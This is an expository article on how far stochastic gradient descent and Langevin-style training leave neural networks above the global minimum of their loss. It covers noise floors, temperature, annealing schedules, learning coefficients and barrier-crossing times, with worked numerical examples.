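# How far stochastic training leaves a neural network from the global minimum of its loss

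## What the gap to the global optimum is and how it arises

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a single number that measures the network's errors. The gap to the global optimum, or excess loss, is the difference between the trained network's loss and the lowest loss that any parameter values could give. Practitioners mostly train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves downhill using noisy estimates of the loss's slope and is not guaranteed to close the gap.

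Let θ be all the parameters together and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on training example i. The training loss is the average L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over the n examples. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The global minimum L* is the lowest value that L can take or, since sometimes no parameters attain a lowest value, the limit that L can approach. For example, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approaches zero without reaching it as the probability of each correct answer approaches one.

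The slope of the loss is zero at both local minima and saddle points. A local minimum has no lower point nearby, but its loss may be far above L*. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are the curvatures of the surface. They usually distinguish the two, because a negative eigenvalue means the loss still falls in some direction.

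One step of SGD is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηgₖ,

where η is the learning rate and gₖ is the average gradient over B examples drawn at random, B being the batch size. On average gₖ equals the gradient of the full loss, and the difference between them is the gradient noise. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, give its covariance as (1/B − 1/n) times the covariance of the single-example gradients. For batches much smaller than the data set, then, doubling B halves the variance.

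### Three kinds of error

A network can do badly on new data for reasons unrelated to SGD. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) splits the error on new data into three parts. Approximation error remains even with the best parameters the architecture allows. Estimation error comes from minimising over a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Optimisation error, the subject here, comes from the algorithm not finding the minimiser of the training loss.

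The gap can be measured on the training loss or on the population loss. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines optimisation error on the training loss, as L at the final parameters minus the lowest attainable L, so it can never be negative. Bottou and colleagues compare the same two sets of parameters on the population loss, where the difference can be negative because stopping early often gives a better population loss than fully minimising the training loss. A large gap is therefore not always bad for the network's user. Jiao and colleagues also point out that many analyses of deep learning assume an optimisation error of zero.

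### How a run falls short

A training run can end above L* for several reasons. It may have found the right valley but still be moving around in it, because every step brings fresh gradient noise. The loss then levels off at a noise floor, and more steps at the same learning rate do not help. The run may instead be in the wrong valley, separated from a lower minimum by a barrier, a stretch of higher loss that a method following the slope climbs only by accident. Or the loss may still have been falling when the training budget ran out. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) saw both plateaus and unfinished descent in one set of image classifiers, where the runs with the smallest learning rates had not settled after 1.6 million steps.

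Saddle points mostly delay SGD. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that along a direction of curvature −γ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηγ and adds noise. SGD escapes, but with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a displacement takes about 6,900 steps to grow a thousandfold.

Standard theory covers these causes unevenly. For a smooth loss of any shape, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, restate the classical guarantee that the squared gradient, averaged over K steps, is at most

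2(L(θ₀) − L*)/(ηK) + ηsV,

where s bounds the curvature and V is the total variance of the noise. The left-hand term is unfinished descent and shrinks with more steps, while the right-hand one is noise and stays. No term stands for barriers. The bound concerns the slope and not the height, and at the bottom of a poor local minimum the slope is zero.

### The noise floor in one dimension

We can calculate the gap exactly for a model with one parameter x and two training examples, with targets 1 and −1, where the loss on each example is half the squared difference between x and the target. The average loss is x²/2 + 1/2. Its minimum, L*, is 1/2, at x = 0, and is above zero because no single value of x matches both targets. With a batch size of one, the gradient is x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability, which is the gradient of the average loss, x, plus noise of variance σ² = 1.

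More generally, let the excess loss be hx²/2, with curvature h (here h = 1), and let the noise ξ have mean zero and variance σ². The SGD step becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)xₜ − ηξₜ.

The first part pulls x towards the minimum, and the second knocks it away. Square both sides and take the average. The noise is independent of xₜ, so the cross term vanishes:

E[xₜ₊₁²] = (1 − ηh)² E[xₜ²] + η²σ².

If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the factor (1 − ηh)² is below one and the average settles at the value v that the recursion leaves unchanged:

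v = η²σ² / (1 − (1 − ηh)²) = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

Multiplying by h/2 gives the stationary excess loss,

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)),

which is about ησ²/4 when the steps are small. Hu and colleagues reach the same formula with Gaussian noise, though the argument uses only its mean and variance. With η = 0.1, h = 1 and σ² = 1 the result is 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026. The two-example model levels off, on average, at a loss of 0.526 instead of 0.5.

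When steps are small, curvature has almost no effect on the floor. In a steeper valley x wanders less, but the same displacement raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel. They no longer cancel when ηh is close to 2. At η = 1.9 the floor is 9.5, twenty times ησ²/4, and when ηh exceeds 2 there is no floor because x diverges. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) conclude in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* that when SGD trains a network, it leaves any minimum whose curvature times the learning rate exceeds 2.

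Halving η to 0.05 lowers the floor to 0.0128, slightly less than half. Doubling the batch instead halves σ² and gives 0.0132, exactly half. Both changes require more examples to reach the floor. From x = 10, where the excess loss is 50, the part of the excess due to the starting point shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step at η = 0.1 and drops below the floor after 36 steps. At η = 0.05 this takes 81 steps. With the doubled batch it takes 40, but each step uses two examples, so the total is 80 examples against 81. Bottou and colleagues find that the two changes also need about the same number of examples for strongly convex losses in general, whose curvature never falls below some positive number c. They add that one cannot raise the learning rate without limit to make a large batch worthwhile.

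Their upper bound on the floor for such losses is ηsσ²/(2c) in one dimension, where s is again the largest curvature. In the example, the bound is 0.05, which is fairly tight at about twice the true value. In many dimensions, s/c can be very large, and the bound grows with it even for a quadratic whose actual floor hardly depends on curvature.

Decaying the learning rate can remove this kind of floor. Hu and colleagues show that in the quadratic, if the learning rate decays roughly as one over the number of steps, the average position and its variance both go to zero, the variance also at a rate of one over the number of steps. However, the smaller steps that remove the noise also make less progress. Averaging the recent parameters reduces the variance with less loss of progress. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, an exponential moving average with a decay factor of 0.99 per step cuts the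 variance in the example to about 9 per cent of its value without averaging. In a lopsided valley, averaging cannot close the whole gap, because the average position is itself off the minimum.

### Temperature

Physics has a ready-made description of a particle that thermal noise shakes about in a landscape. The Gibbs distribution assigns each θ a probability density proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where the temperature T measures the strength of the shaking in units of loss. For the quadratic this is a bell curve of variance T/h, so the average excess loss is (h/2)(T/h) = T/2. SGD with small steps gave ησ²/4. The two agree if

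T = ησ²/2,

which is 0.05 in the example.

With d directions and noise of variance σ² in each, the floors add up to dT/2. A million directions at T = 0.05 would hold the loss 25,000 above its minimum, so in a large network that trains at all, either the noise in a typical direction must be far weaker than in this toy model, or the run must be too short for the noise to raise the loss that far. A direction of curvature h takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that the weights keep spreading along nearly flat directions throughout the observed run while they settle along sharp ones.

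The temperature also affects how easily training crosses barriers. At T = 0.05, the Gibbs density at the top of a barrier of height 1 is e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, of the density at the bottom. At T = 0.5 it is 14 per cent, but the noise floor is ten times higher. This tradeoff underlies the guarantees that Langevin dynamics, which deliberately adds Gaussian noise, comes near L* given enough time.

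SGD may not follow a Gibbs distribution at all. Jastrzębski and colleagues derive one by assuming noise of equal strength in every direction, a vanishingly small ratio of learning rate to batch size and an exponentially long run, but they call these assumptions too restrictive for practical training. If the noise varies by direction, long runs with small steps gather near the lowest point of an "energy" that depends on both the loss and the noise. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) stresses that this point need not be the global minimum of the loss.

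### When the network can fit every example

The two-example model has a floor because the examples' gradients at x = 0 point in opposite directions, so a step on either one moves x away from the minimum. Suppose instead that both examples have their minimum at x = 0, with curvatures 0.5 and 1.5. The average curvature is still 1 and the gradients still differ, but the difference shrinks along with x. At η = 0.1 each step multiplies x by 0.95 or 0.85, so x² falls by about 19 per cent per step on average and approaches zero without any reduction in the learning rate.

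This is called interpolation. Some θ minimises the loss on every example at once, and the gradient noise is zero there. A network with enough parameters to do this is overparameterised. For smooth convex losses, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that after K steps at a constant learning rate η, the expected gap is at most of order 1/(ηK) + ησ*², up to logarithmic factors, where σ*² is the noise variance at the minimum. Under interpolation σ*² is zero, so only the 1/(ηK) term remains, and it shrinks as K grows. If the loss is also strongly convex, the gap shrinks geometrically, as in the toy example. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) notes that a small positive σ*² leaves a correspondingly small floor.

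Network losses are not convex, so these results apply at best within a single valley of the loss, and interpolation does not close the gap left when training stops before it converges. Interpolation also does not hold in every case. Sadrtdinov and colleagues class most large foundation models as underparameterised, because their data sets are too large to memorise, and expect overparameterisation in cases such as fine-tuning a large model on a small data set.

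### Bounding a gap when L* is unknown

In the toy model, the global minimum L* can be found with algebra. For an interpolating network whose loss cannot go below zero, L* is often zero. For most other networks L* is unknown, so the gap has to be estimated some other way.

The theorem of Schliserman and Koren is good evidence about how fast the gap shrinks, but its bound is too loose to show how large the gap is at any realistic point in training. The bound includes a factor of 1,056 and the cube of a logarithm. For an interpolating problem with largest curvature 1, a start at distance 1 from the minimum, and η = 1, the bound on the gap after a million steps is about 3.4, although the gap at the start was at most 0.5.

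A lower bound on L*, usually zero, gives an upper bound on the gap. For the two-example model at η = 0.1, this upper bound is 0.526, twenty times the true gap of 0.026, because nearly all of that loss is unavoidable. If a second run with a better optimiser reaches a lower loss, the first run's gap is at least the difference between the two losses. Rerunning the model at η = 0.05 lowers the loss to 0.513, so the first gap was at least 0.013. This lower bound is much closer to the true gap than the upper bound is.

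A flat training curve doesn't show how far the loss is from its global minimum. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, 2026) describes a systematic test for this gap, using a list of procedures, fixed in advance, that try to find parameters with lower loss for the same network. If any procedure succeeds, the gap is at least as large as the reduction in loss. If they all fail, this proves little unless one can separately show that the procedures would have detected any large gap. Yeganegi could show this for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on a task with a known optimum, and the resulting bounds were within factors of 1.74 to 3.02 of the true gap.

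## Langevin training: adding noise on purpose to reach the global minimum

A high temperature helps a run cross barriers but also raises its noise floor, so simulated annealing, a method from the early 1980s, starts hot and cools gradually. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) describes the method for a finite set of states, each with a loss. The algorithm picks a random neighbour of the current state and moves there if the loss is no higher, or with probability exp(−Δ/T) if the loss is higher by Δ. At a fixed temperature T, the long-run visits follow the Gibbs distribution, which at low T puts nearly all its probability on the lowest-loss states. The algorithm cools gradually because a run that starts cold would take far too long to reach that distribution.

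Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slow the cooling must be. Let D be the smallest climb that is enough to get from any state to a global minimum. If the temperature after t steps is

T(t) = c / log(1 + t),

the probability of being at a global minimum tends to one if and only if c is at least D. The intuition is that an attempt to climb out of a valley of depth D succeeds with probability of about exp(−D/T), which under this schedule is (1 + t) to the power −D/c. Added up over all t, these probabilities are infinite when c ≥ D, so the run never stops escaping. When c is smaller the sum is finite, and the escapes eventually stop, possibly with the run in the wrong valley. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) describes the same risk of getting stuck when the states form a continuous space.

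This cooling is extremely slow. With D = c = 1, the temperature reaches 0.05 after about 485 million steps and 0.01 after about 3 × 10⁴³. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis caution that the theory offers little guidance for practice. Their bound on the probability that annealing has missed every global minimum falls as a power of t, while the bound for a random walk that ignores the cost falls exponentially. The constants are so large that the analysis cannot show annealing to be better than exhaustive search. In the experiments they review, researchers cooled geometrically, much faster than Hajek's condition allows, and had mixed results. On one graph-partitioning problem, annealing was at best about 5 per cent better than older heuristics given equal computing time.

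### The Langevin equation

A network's parameters vary continuously and its gradient is available, so there is no need to propose moves at random. Langevin dynamics follows the gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, equally strong in every direction. On a computer this becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + √(2ηT) ξₖ,

where ξₖ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. In the simplest model of SGD the temperature was ησ²/2, tied to the learning rate. Here the user chooses T separately.

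The Gibbs distribution is stationary because the effects of the gradient and the noise cancel. Across many independent runs with density p(θ), the gradient moves the runs downhill, which is a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads them from dense regions into sparse ones, which is a flow of −T∇p. If p is proportional to exp(−L/T), then ∇p = −p∇L/T, so the second flow equals +p∇L and cancels the first at every point. The cancellation is exact only in continuous time, which is why the floor in the one-dimensional example was about 0.026 and not T/2 = 0.025.

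Lowering T concentrates the Gibbs distribution on global minima. Between two points whose losses differ by 0.1, the ratio of densities is about 7 at T = 0.05 and about 22,000 at T = 0.01, and it grows without limit as T goes to zero. The distribution exists only if exp(−L/T) has a finite integral. With plain cross-entropy and separable data the integral is infinite, because the loss stays low however large the weights become. Weight decay, which adds a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, makes the integral finite, but L* is then the minimum of the penalised loss.

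### A guarantee with stochastic gradients

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) replaces the full gradient with a minibatch estimate and keeps the added noise. In *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) proved a finite-time guarantee for SGLD without assuming convexity. They assume that each example's loss is non-negative, has bounded value and gradient at the origin, and has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most M. Far from the origin, the negative gradient must point back inwards, which they ensure by requiring θ·∇ℓᵢ(θ) ≥ m‖θ‖² − b for some positive m. The variance of the minibatch noise must be at most proportional to δ times a quadratic in ‖θ‖, where δ is roughly one over the batch size. The starting distribution must have thin tails.

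Write β for 1/T and r for the spectral gap, which sets how fast Langevin dynamics forgets its starting point. The expected excess population loss is then at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(β(β + d)²/r) (δ^(1/4) log(1/ε) + ε) + (β + d)²/(rn) + d log(β + 1)/β.

The user picks ε, which in turn dictates a learning rate of at most (ε/log(1/ε))⁴ and a number of steps of order β(d + β)/(rε⁴). The first term bounds the error from SGLD not having reached the Gibbs distribution, and the second bounds the difference between training and population loss for a Gibbs sample. The last term bounds how far the average training loss of a Gibbs sample lies above its minimum. Its exact form is

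E[L] − L* ≤ (d/2β) log((eM/m)(bβ/d + 1)).

The proof writes the average loss as T times the entropy of the Gibbs distribution minus T times the logarithm of its normalising constant. The entropy is at most that of a Gaussian with the same second moment, which bounds the first term. The loss around a minimiser rises no faster than a quadratic of curvature M, so the normalising constant is at least that of the quadratic, which bounds the second term.

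For a round bowl, L = h‖θ‖²/2, the constants are M = m = h and b = 0. The logarithm is then 1, so the bound is dT/2, which is the exact average excess loss. With d = 1,000,000, an average excess of 0.01 requires T = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

For other losses, the logarithm matters. Suppose M = 1 and the loss without weight decay has a gradient norm of at most 1. A weight decay of γ = 10⁻⁴ then gives m = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and b = 5,000. At T = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the logarithm is about 23, so the theorem only guarantees an excess below 0.23. Guaranteeing an excess below 0.01 requires lowering T to about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

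Some of that logarithm reflects a real effect rather than slack in the proof. Imagine a second valley 100 times flatter than the deepest one in every direction. Because it holds more volume, the Gibbs distribution gives it more probability unless its floor is more than (dT/2) log 100 higher, which is 0.046 at T = 2 × 10⁻⁸. A sample could therefore sit in a valley whose floor is 0.04 above L*, and fluctuations would add another 0.01. The formula dT/2 gives the height above the valley's floor, which equals the gap to L* only if that floor is at L*.

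Much of this may not apply to real networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind existing global guarantees for SGLD probably fail for neural networks. Even in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, the gradient can grow faster than linearly with the parameters, so no fixed M exists. The settings are also far from those used in practice. Raginsky and colleagues suggest a batch size of at least 1/η to control the minibatch noise. At ε = 0.1, this means a batch of about 281,000 examples and a learning rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the theorem still multiplies ε by β(β + d)²/r.

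### Degenerate minima

The dT/2 formula adds T/2 for every parameter, but many changes to a network's parameters have no effect on its loss. For example, a neuron with ReLU activation outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Noise that changes the weights in this way doesn't raise the loss.

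Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with degenerate minima of this kind, replaces the count of parameters by a measure of volume. Consider the volume of parameters near a minimum whose excess loss is below some small E. In a d-dimensional bowl it is proportional to E^(d/2). More generally it scales as E^λ, up to logarithmic factors, and λ is the learning coefficient. A single direction in which the loss is x² contributes 1/2, one in which it is x⁴ contributes 1/4, and one with no effect contributes nothing. The Gibbs distribution then gives the excess loss E a density proportional to

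E^(λ−1) exp(−E/T),

which has mean λT. Setting λ = d/2 recovers the old formula.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) states that λ is never above d/2 and is often below it, largely because changing the parameters in some directions leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a network with a million parameters has λ = 1,000 at its global minimum. An excess of 0.01 then requires T = 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times higher than if λ were d/2.

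Researchers estimate λ by solving the formula for it. They start a Langevin sampler at a trained solution, add a spring-like penalty that keeps it nearby, and divide the average rise in loss by the temperature. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) apply this estimator to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the sampler may cross into another basin if the temperature is too high, and it hardly moves and gives a noisy estimate if the temperature is too low.

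These estimates describe the solution that training found, which need not be a global minimum. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) distinguishes the coefficient at a given solution from the global one, which is the smallest value over all optimal parameters. A network stuck at a local minimum 0.5 above L* could have a tiny λ there, and λT would not measure that gap of 0.5.

### The time to cross a barrier

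Everything so far concerns the Gibbs distribution, which a run may take very long to reach. The Kramers–Arrhenius law says that the average time to escape over a barrier of height H grows as exp(H/T). In one dimension, with curvature 1 at the bottom of the valley and −1 at the top of the barrier, the time is about

2π exp(H/T).

For each temperature, the table compares the time needed to cross a barrier of 0.1 with the resulting accuracy. Time is in units of the Langevin equation, so at a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten steps.

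| Temperature T | Excess loss dT/2, d = 1,000,000 | Excess loss λT, λ = 1,000 | Time to cross a barrier of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 10 | 140,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0.01 | about e^10,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.00002 | about e^5,000,000 |

Both excess-loss formulas hold only near a minimum, so the largest entries mean only that the run would leave the valley. Degeneracy greatly lowers the excess-loss floor, but at T = 10⁻⁵ even a run of 10¹² time units can cross barriers only up to about 0.00026 high.

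Real networks may escape local minima more easily than the one-dimensional case suggests. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that when very many paths lead out of a local minimum, the chance of escape can be substantial even if each path is unlikely. The wait also depends on the shape of the pass. Under the Eyring–Kramers law, the many-dimensional version, a pass 1 per cent flatter than the valley in each of a million directions shortens the wait by a factor of about e^5,000. That halves the exponent in the table at T = 10⁻⁵, but reduces it by only a thousandth at T = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

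The same law appears in the SGLD theorem through the spectral gap r. Raginsky and colleagues note that 1/r must grow exponentially in β when the loss has several local minima. Their general estimate of 1/r is also exponential in d, though they hope for better estimates on particular problems. With the general estimate, they suggest letting β grow like log n. The excess loss then shrinks only as 1/log n, so going from a thousand examples to a million halves it.

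Finding a local minimum takes much less computation than finding the global one. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove that SGLD reaches an approximate local minimum of the population loss in polynomial time, provided that the training loss stays close to a smooth population loss everywhere. Their result does not bound how far this local minimum lies above L*.

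Langevin training can take less time if the noisy phase only has to find a point from which gradient descent leads to the global minimum. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, run Langevin dynamics at a moderate temperature, keep the point with the lowest loss, and follow the gradient down from there without noise. Let p be the allowed probability of failure, ε the target excess loss, and a an excess loss low enough that descent from any point below it leads to the global minimum. By their approximations, annealing takes a time of about exp(H log(1/p)/ε), while their method with a single Langevin run takes about exp(H log(1/p)/a) plus a descent time proportional to log(1/ε).

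For H = 0.1, p = 0.05, ε = 0.001 and a = 0.05, annealing takes about e³⁰⁰ units of time, while the noisy phase of the combined method takes about 400. Both figures are low-temperature approximations, reliable only for the rough size of the exponent, but the difference is enormous.

This approach may not work in high dimension. With a million stiff directions, keeping the average excess dT/2 below the margin a = 0.05 needs T below 10⁻⁷, and crossing a barrier of 0.1 then takes a time of about e^1,000,000. That is the time needed to use the margin to make sure a run is in the right basin. A run could be in that basin at a higher loss, so getting there may take less time. Kontoyiannis and Meyn themselves warn of potentially significant limits in high dimension. Keeping the best of N independent Gibbs samples at a fixed temperature shrinks the excess only as N^(−2/d). With d = 1,000,000, drawing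 a million samples instead of one would reduce it by about 0.003 per cent.

### Staying close to the start

Training does not take exponential time if it never has to cross a barrier. In lazy training, the network's output is multiplied by a large enough factor α that small changes to the weights can fit the data, and the output is nearly linear in the weights within that small neighbourhood.

Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, show that up to any fixed time t the expected gap is at most of order

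exp(−cκ²t) + α^(−1/q)

for any q > 1. Here c is the strong convexity of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and κ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The second term covers runs in which the weights leave the neighbourhood, an event whose probability falls as 1/α.

Their SGLD is a continuous-time model of ordinary SGD, with noise that depends on the parameters and vanishes at the minimum. Unlike the SGLD that Raginsky and colleagues studied, it has no added noise at a fixed temperature, and so no dT/2 floor. The result supports the view that interpolating networks can train to the global minimum, but it is not evidence that they would reach it with constant Langevin noise.

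The speed is also modest. In an experiment with 600 hidden neurons and 800 examples, Oberweis and Cayci plot a reference rate of exp(−κ²t) with κ = 0.01122. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 55,000 units of time, or 5.5 million of their simulation steps.

### Fluctuations in a small network

In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) tested the quadratic picture on a network with 883 weights. They trained it to essentially zero loss on 300 random inputs with random labels, then ran Langevin dynamics from there with exact gradients, so the added noise was the only noise.

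The average loss rose in proportion to T, and the fluctuations followed the gamma distribution expected for a quadratic valley. The fit implied 20 to 60 stiff directions, which gives an average excess loss of 10T to 30T. If every weight had counted as a stiff direction, the excess would have been about 441T. The number of stiff directions rose and fell with the number of training examples close to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction switches from one class to another.

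Yet the valley was not quadratic, since a quadratic valley has the same curvature and relaxation time at every temperature. In this network, the curvature grew in proportion to T. The relaxation time, over which the loss stays correlated with its earlier values, scaled as 1/T and changed by four orders of magnitude over the range tested. Jules and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss. Once the network classifies an example with confidence, the loss on it is roughly B exp(ax), where x is how far the weights have moved in the direction that brings the decision boundary closer. The second derivative of this loss is a² times the loss itself, so hotter runs, which have higher loss, also have higher curvature.

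In their one-dimensional model the boundary can also retreat only a distance x₀ before it meets another example. The average loss is then about

T / (ax₀ + log(T/B) − 0.577).

With ax₀ = 20 and B = 1, this excess is 0.08T at T = 10⁻³ and 0.13T at T = 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.5T for a quadratic. Because the factor in front of T changes with temperature, a λ measured at one temperature only roughly predicts the excess at another. Cooling also slows relaxation. If the relaxation time kept scaling as 1/T, going from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ would make sampling 500 times slower even without a barrier.

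All of these runs began at a minimum. When Jules and colleagues started the Langevin run from random weights instead, the loss did not reach a steady state. Late in the run, its average scaled as 0.0027 T^0.22. At T = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ the average is about 10⁻⁴, more than ten times the loss that 60 stiff directions would give.

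## Treating minibatch noise as a temperature

Jules and colleagues chose a temperature for their Langevin runs and added noise to match. Plain SGD has no temperature setting, but if its gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, it behaves like Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. The Gibbs distribution then describes how far SGD's loss stays above a minimum and which valleys SGD spends its time in.

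Three papers from 2017 brought this idea into modern machine learning. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei tuned SGD to sample from a Bayesian posterior. Smith and Le used the idea to predict the best batch size in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and Jastrzębski and colleagues used it to explain why some settings lead to flatter minima. The mathematics is older, and Jastrzębski and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Heskes and Kappen for batches of one example.

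### From SGD steps to the Langevin equation

Let C(θ) be the covariance of the gradients of single examples. For batches much smaller than the data set, the gradient noise has covariance C/B, and by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when B is large enough. One step of SGD is then

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + (η/√B) εₖ,

where εₖ has mean zero and covariance C.

Now let each step take η units of time, so that the gradient moves the weights with velocity −∇L. The noise in each step has covariance η²C/B. Independent noise adds up in variance, so the 1/η steps in one unit of time contribute ηC/B in total. The continuous process with the same drift and the same noise per unit of time is the stochastic differential equation

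dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^(1/2) dW.

The learning rate and batch size now appear only as the ratio η/B. If the noise has the same variance σ₁² in every direction and at every point, this is the Langevin equation with 2T = ησ₁²/B, so

T = ησ₁²/(2B).

This is the earlier formula T = ησ²/2, because the minibatch variance σ² is σ₁²/B. With σ₁² = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 128, the temperature is 0.00039. Momentum raises the temperature by carrying part of each step into the next. Mandt and colleagues show that carrying over a fraction 1 − μ multiplies the noise by 1/μ, so carrying over the commonly used fraction of 0.9 makes T ten times higher at the same learning rate.

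Mandt and colleagues did not need the noise to be equal in all directions. They assumed Gaussian noise with a constant covariance, small steps, and a quadratic loss with Hessian H around the minimum. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C.

The average excess loss is half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of HΣ. Taking the trace of both sides gives

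E[L] − L_min = η tr(C)/(4B),

where L_min is the loss at the bottom of the valley. For equal noise this is dT/2 again. The floor within a quadratic valley therefore depends on the total variance of the noise and not on how it is spread over the directions. Equal noise matters when we compare one valley with another.

The Bayesian posterior provides a natural reference point for T. It weights each θ by its prior probability times the probability that θ assigns to the data. When L is the average negative log-probability over n examples, the second factor is exp(−nL), which is the Gibbs weight at T = 1/n. For equal noise, the learning rate that Mandt and colleagues recommend for sampling from the posterior gives exactly this temperature. With 50,000 examples, 1/n is 0.00002, so the run at T = 0.00039 is about 20 times hotter than the posterior.

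Smith and Le expected test accuracy to peak at some fixed value of nT, where the depth and breadth of minima are best balanced. The best batch size should then be proportional to both the learning rate η and the training set size n. When they trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on MNIST handwritten digits, the best batch size grew in proportion to η over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to n above about 20,000 examples. These results support the view that η/B controls the noise.

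### Time spent in two basins

Suppose the loss has two minima, A and B, with losses L_A and L_B and Hessians H_A and H_B. Near A, the Gibbs density is proportional to

exp(−L_A/T) exp(−(θ − θ_A)ᵀH_A(θ − θ_A)/(2T)).

The second factor is a Gaussian bump, and its integral is (2πT)^(d/2)/√(det H_A). The same holds for B. Dividing one integral by the other cancels the powers of T and leaves the ratio of the time spent in each basin:

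p_A/p_B = √(det H_B/det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/T).

The square root compares the widths of the basins and the exponential compares their depths. (Jastrzębski and colleagues print an exponent a quarter of this size, but solving their own stochastic equation gives the one here.)

Let A be 0.01 deeper than B but twice as curved in 100 directions. The square root is then 2⁻⁵⁰, and the run spends more time in A only if exp(0.01/T) exceeds 2⁵⁰. This requires

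T < 0.01/(50 log 2) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

At a high enough temperature, SGD spends most of its time in B, the worse but wider basin. With η = 0.1 and σ₁² = 1, this happens at batch sizes below about 173. At a batch size of 128, SGD would spend about 8,600 times as long in B as in A, and at 256 it would spend about 15 million times as long in A as in B.

At the switching temperature, fluctuations in those 100 directions add 100T/2, or 0.014, to the average loss in either basin. The basins differ in depth by 0.01, so while the noise continues, being in the wrong basin contributes less to the gap than the fluctuations do. If the user then decays the learning rate to zero, the fluctuations disappear, but the 0.01 remains unless the run returns to A before the noise dies out.

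The ratio assumes that the run has moved between the basins many times. If the barrier is 0.01 above B and the one-dimensional crossing time 2π exp(H/T) applies, one crossing from B at the switching temperature takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ units of time. In a million steps at η = 0.1, a run would typically cross barriers only up to about 0.003 high. A real run's final basin probably depends mostly on where the run went earlier, at higher loss, which the ratio does not describe.

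### Changing the learning rate and batch size together

If only η/B matters, multiplying η and B by the same factor should leave the learning curve unchanged when plotted against the number of passes through the data. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. A VGG11 convolutional network had similar learning curves with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and with η = 0.005 and B = 640. Cycling the batch size between 128 and 640 also gave a curve similar to the one from cycling the learning rate over the matching range. When they increased the batch size from 50, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size matched the original curve better than scaling it in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

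They also trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Higher η/B was associated with lower curvature at the end of training, as the two-basin ratio would suggest. However, they kept only the runs with about 100 per cent training accuracy, so these runs cannot show whether SGD ends in a wider minimum even when a narrower one has lower loss.

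In their experiment with cyclic schedules, wider minima did not consistently have higher losses. Training with a constant learning rate ended with a largest curvature of 19.5 and a loss of 0.056. Three cyclic schedules roughly halved that curvature and ended with losses of 0.054, 0.057 and 0.067, of which only the last was clearly higher.

When η = 0.1 and B = 50 were scaled up by too large a common factor, the equivalence failed and the validation curves separated, more so with a smaller training set. Jastrzębski and colleagues expected this, because large steps no longer approximate a continuous process and the central limit argument fails when the batch is a large part of the data. A batch containing half of the data, drawn without repeats, also has only half the noise variance that the η/B rule assumes.

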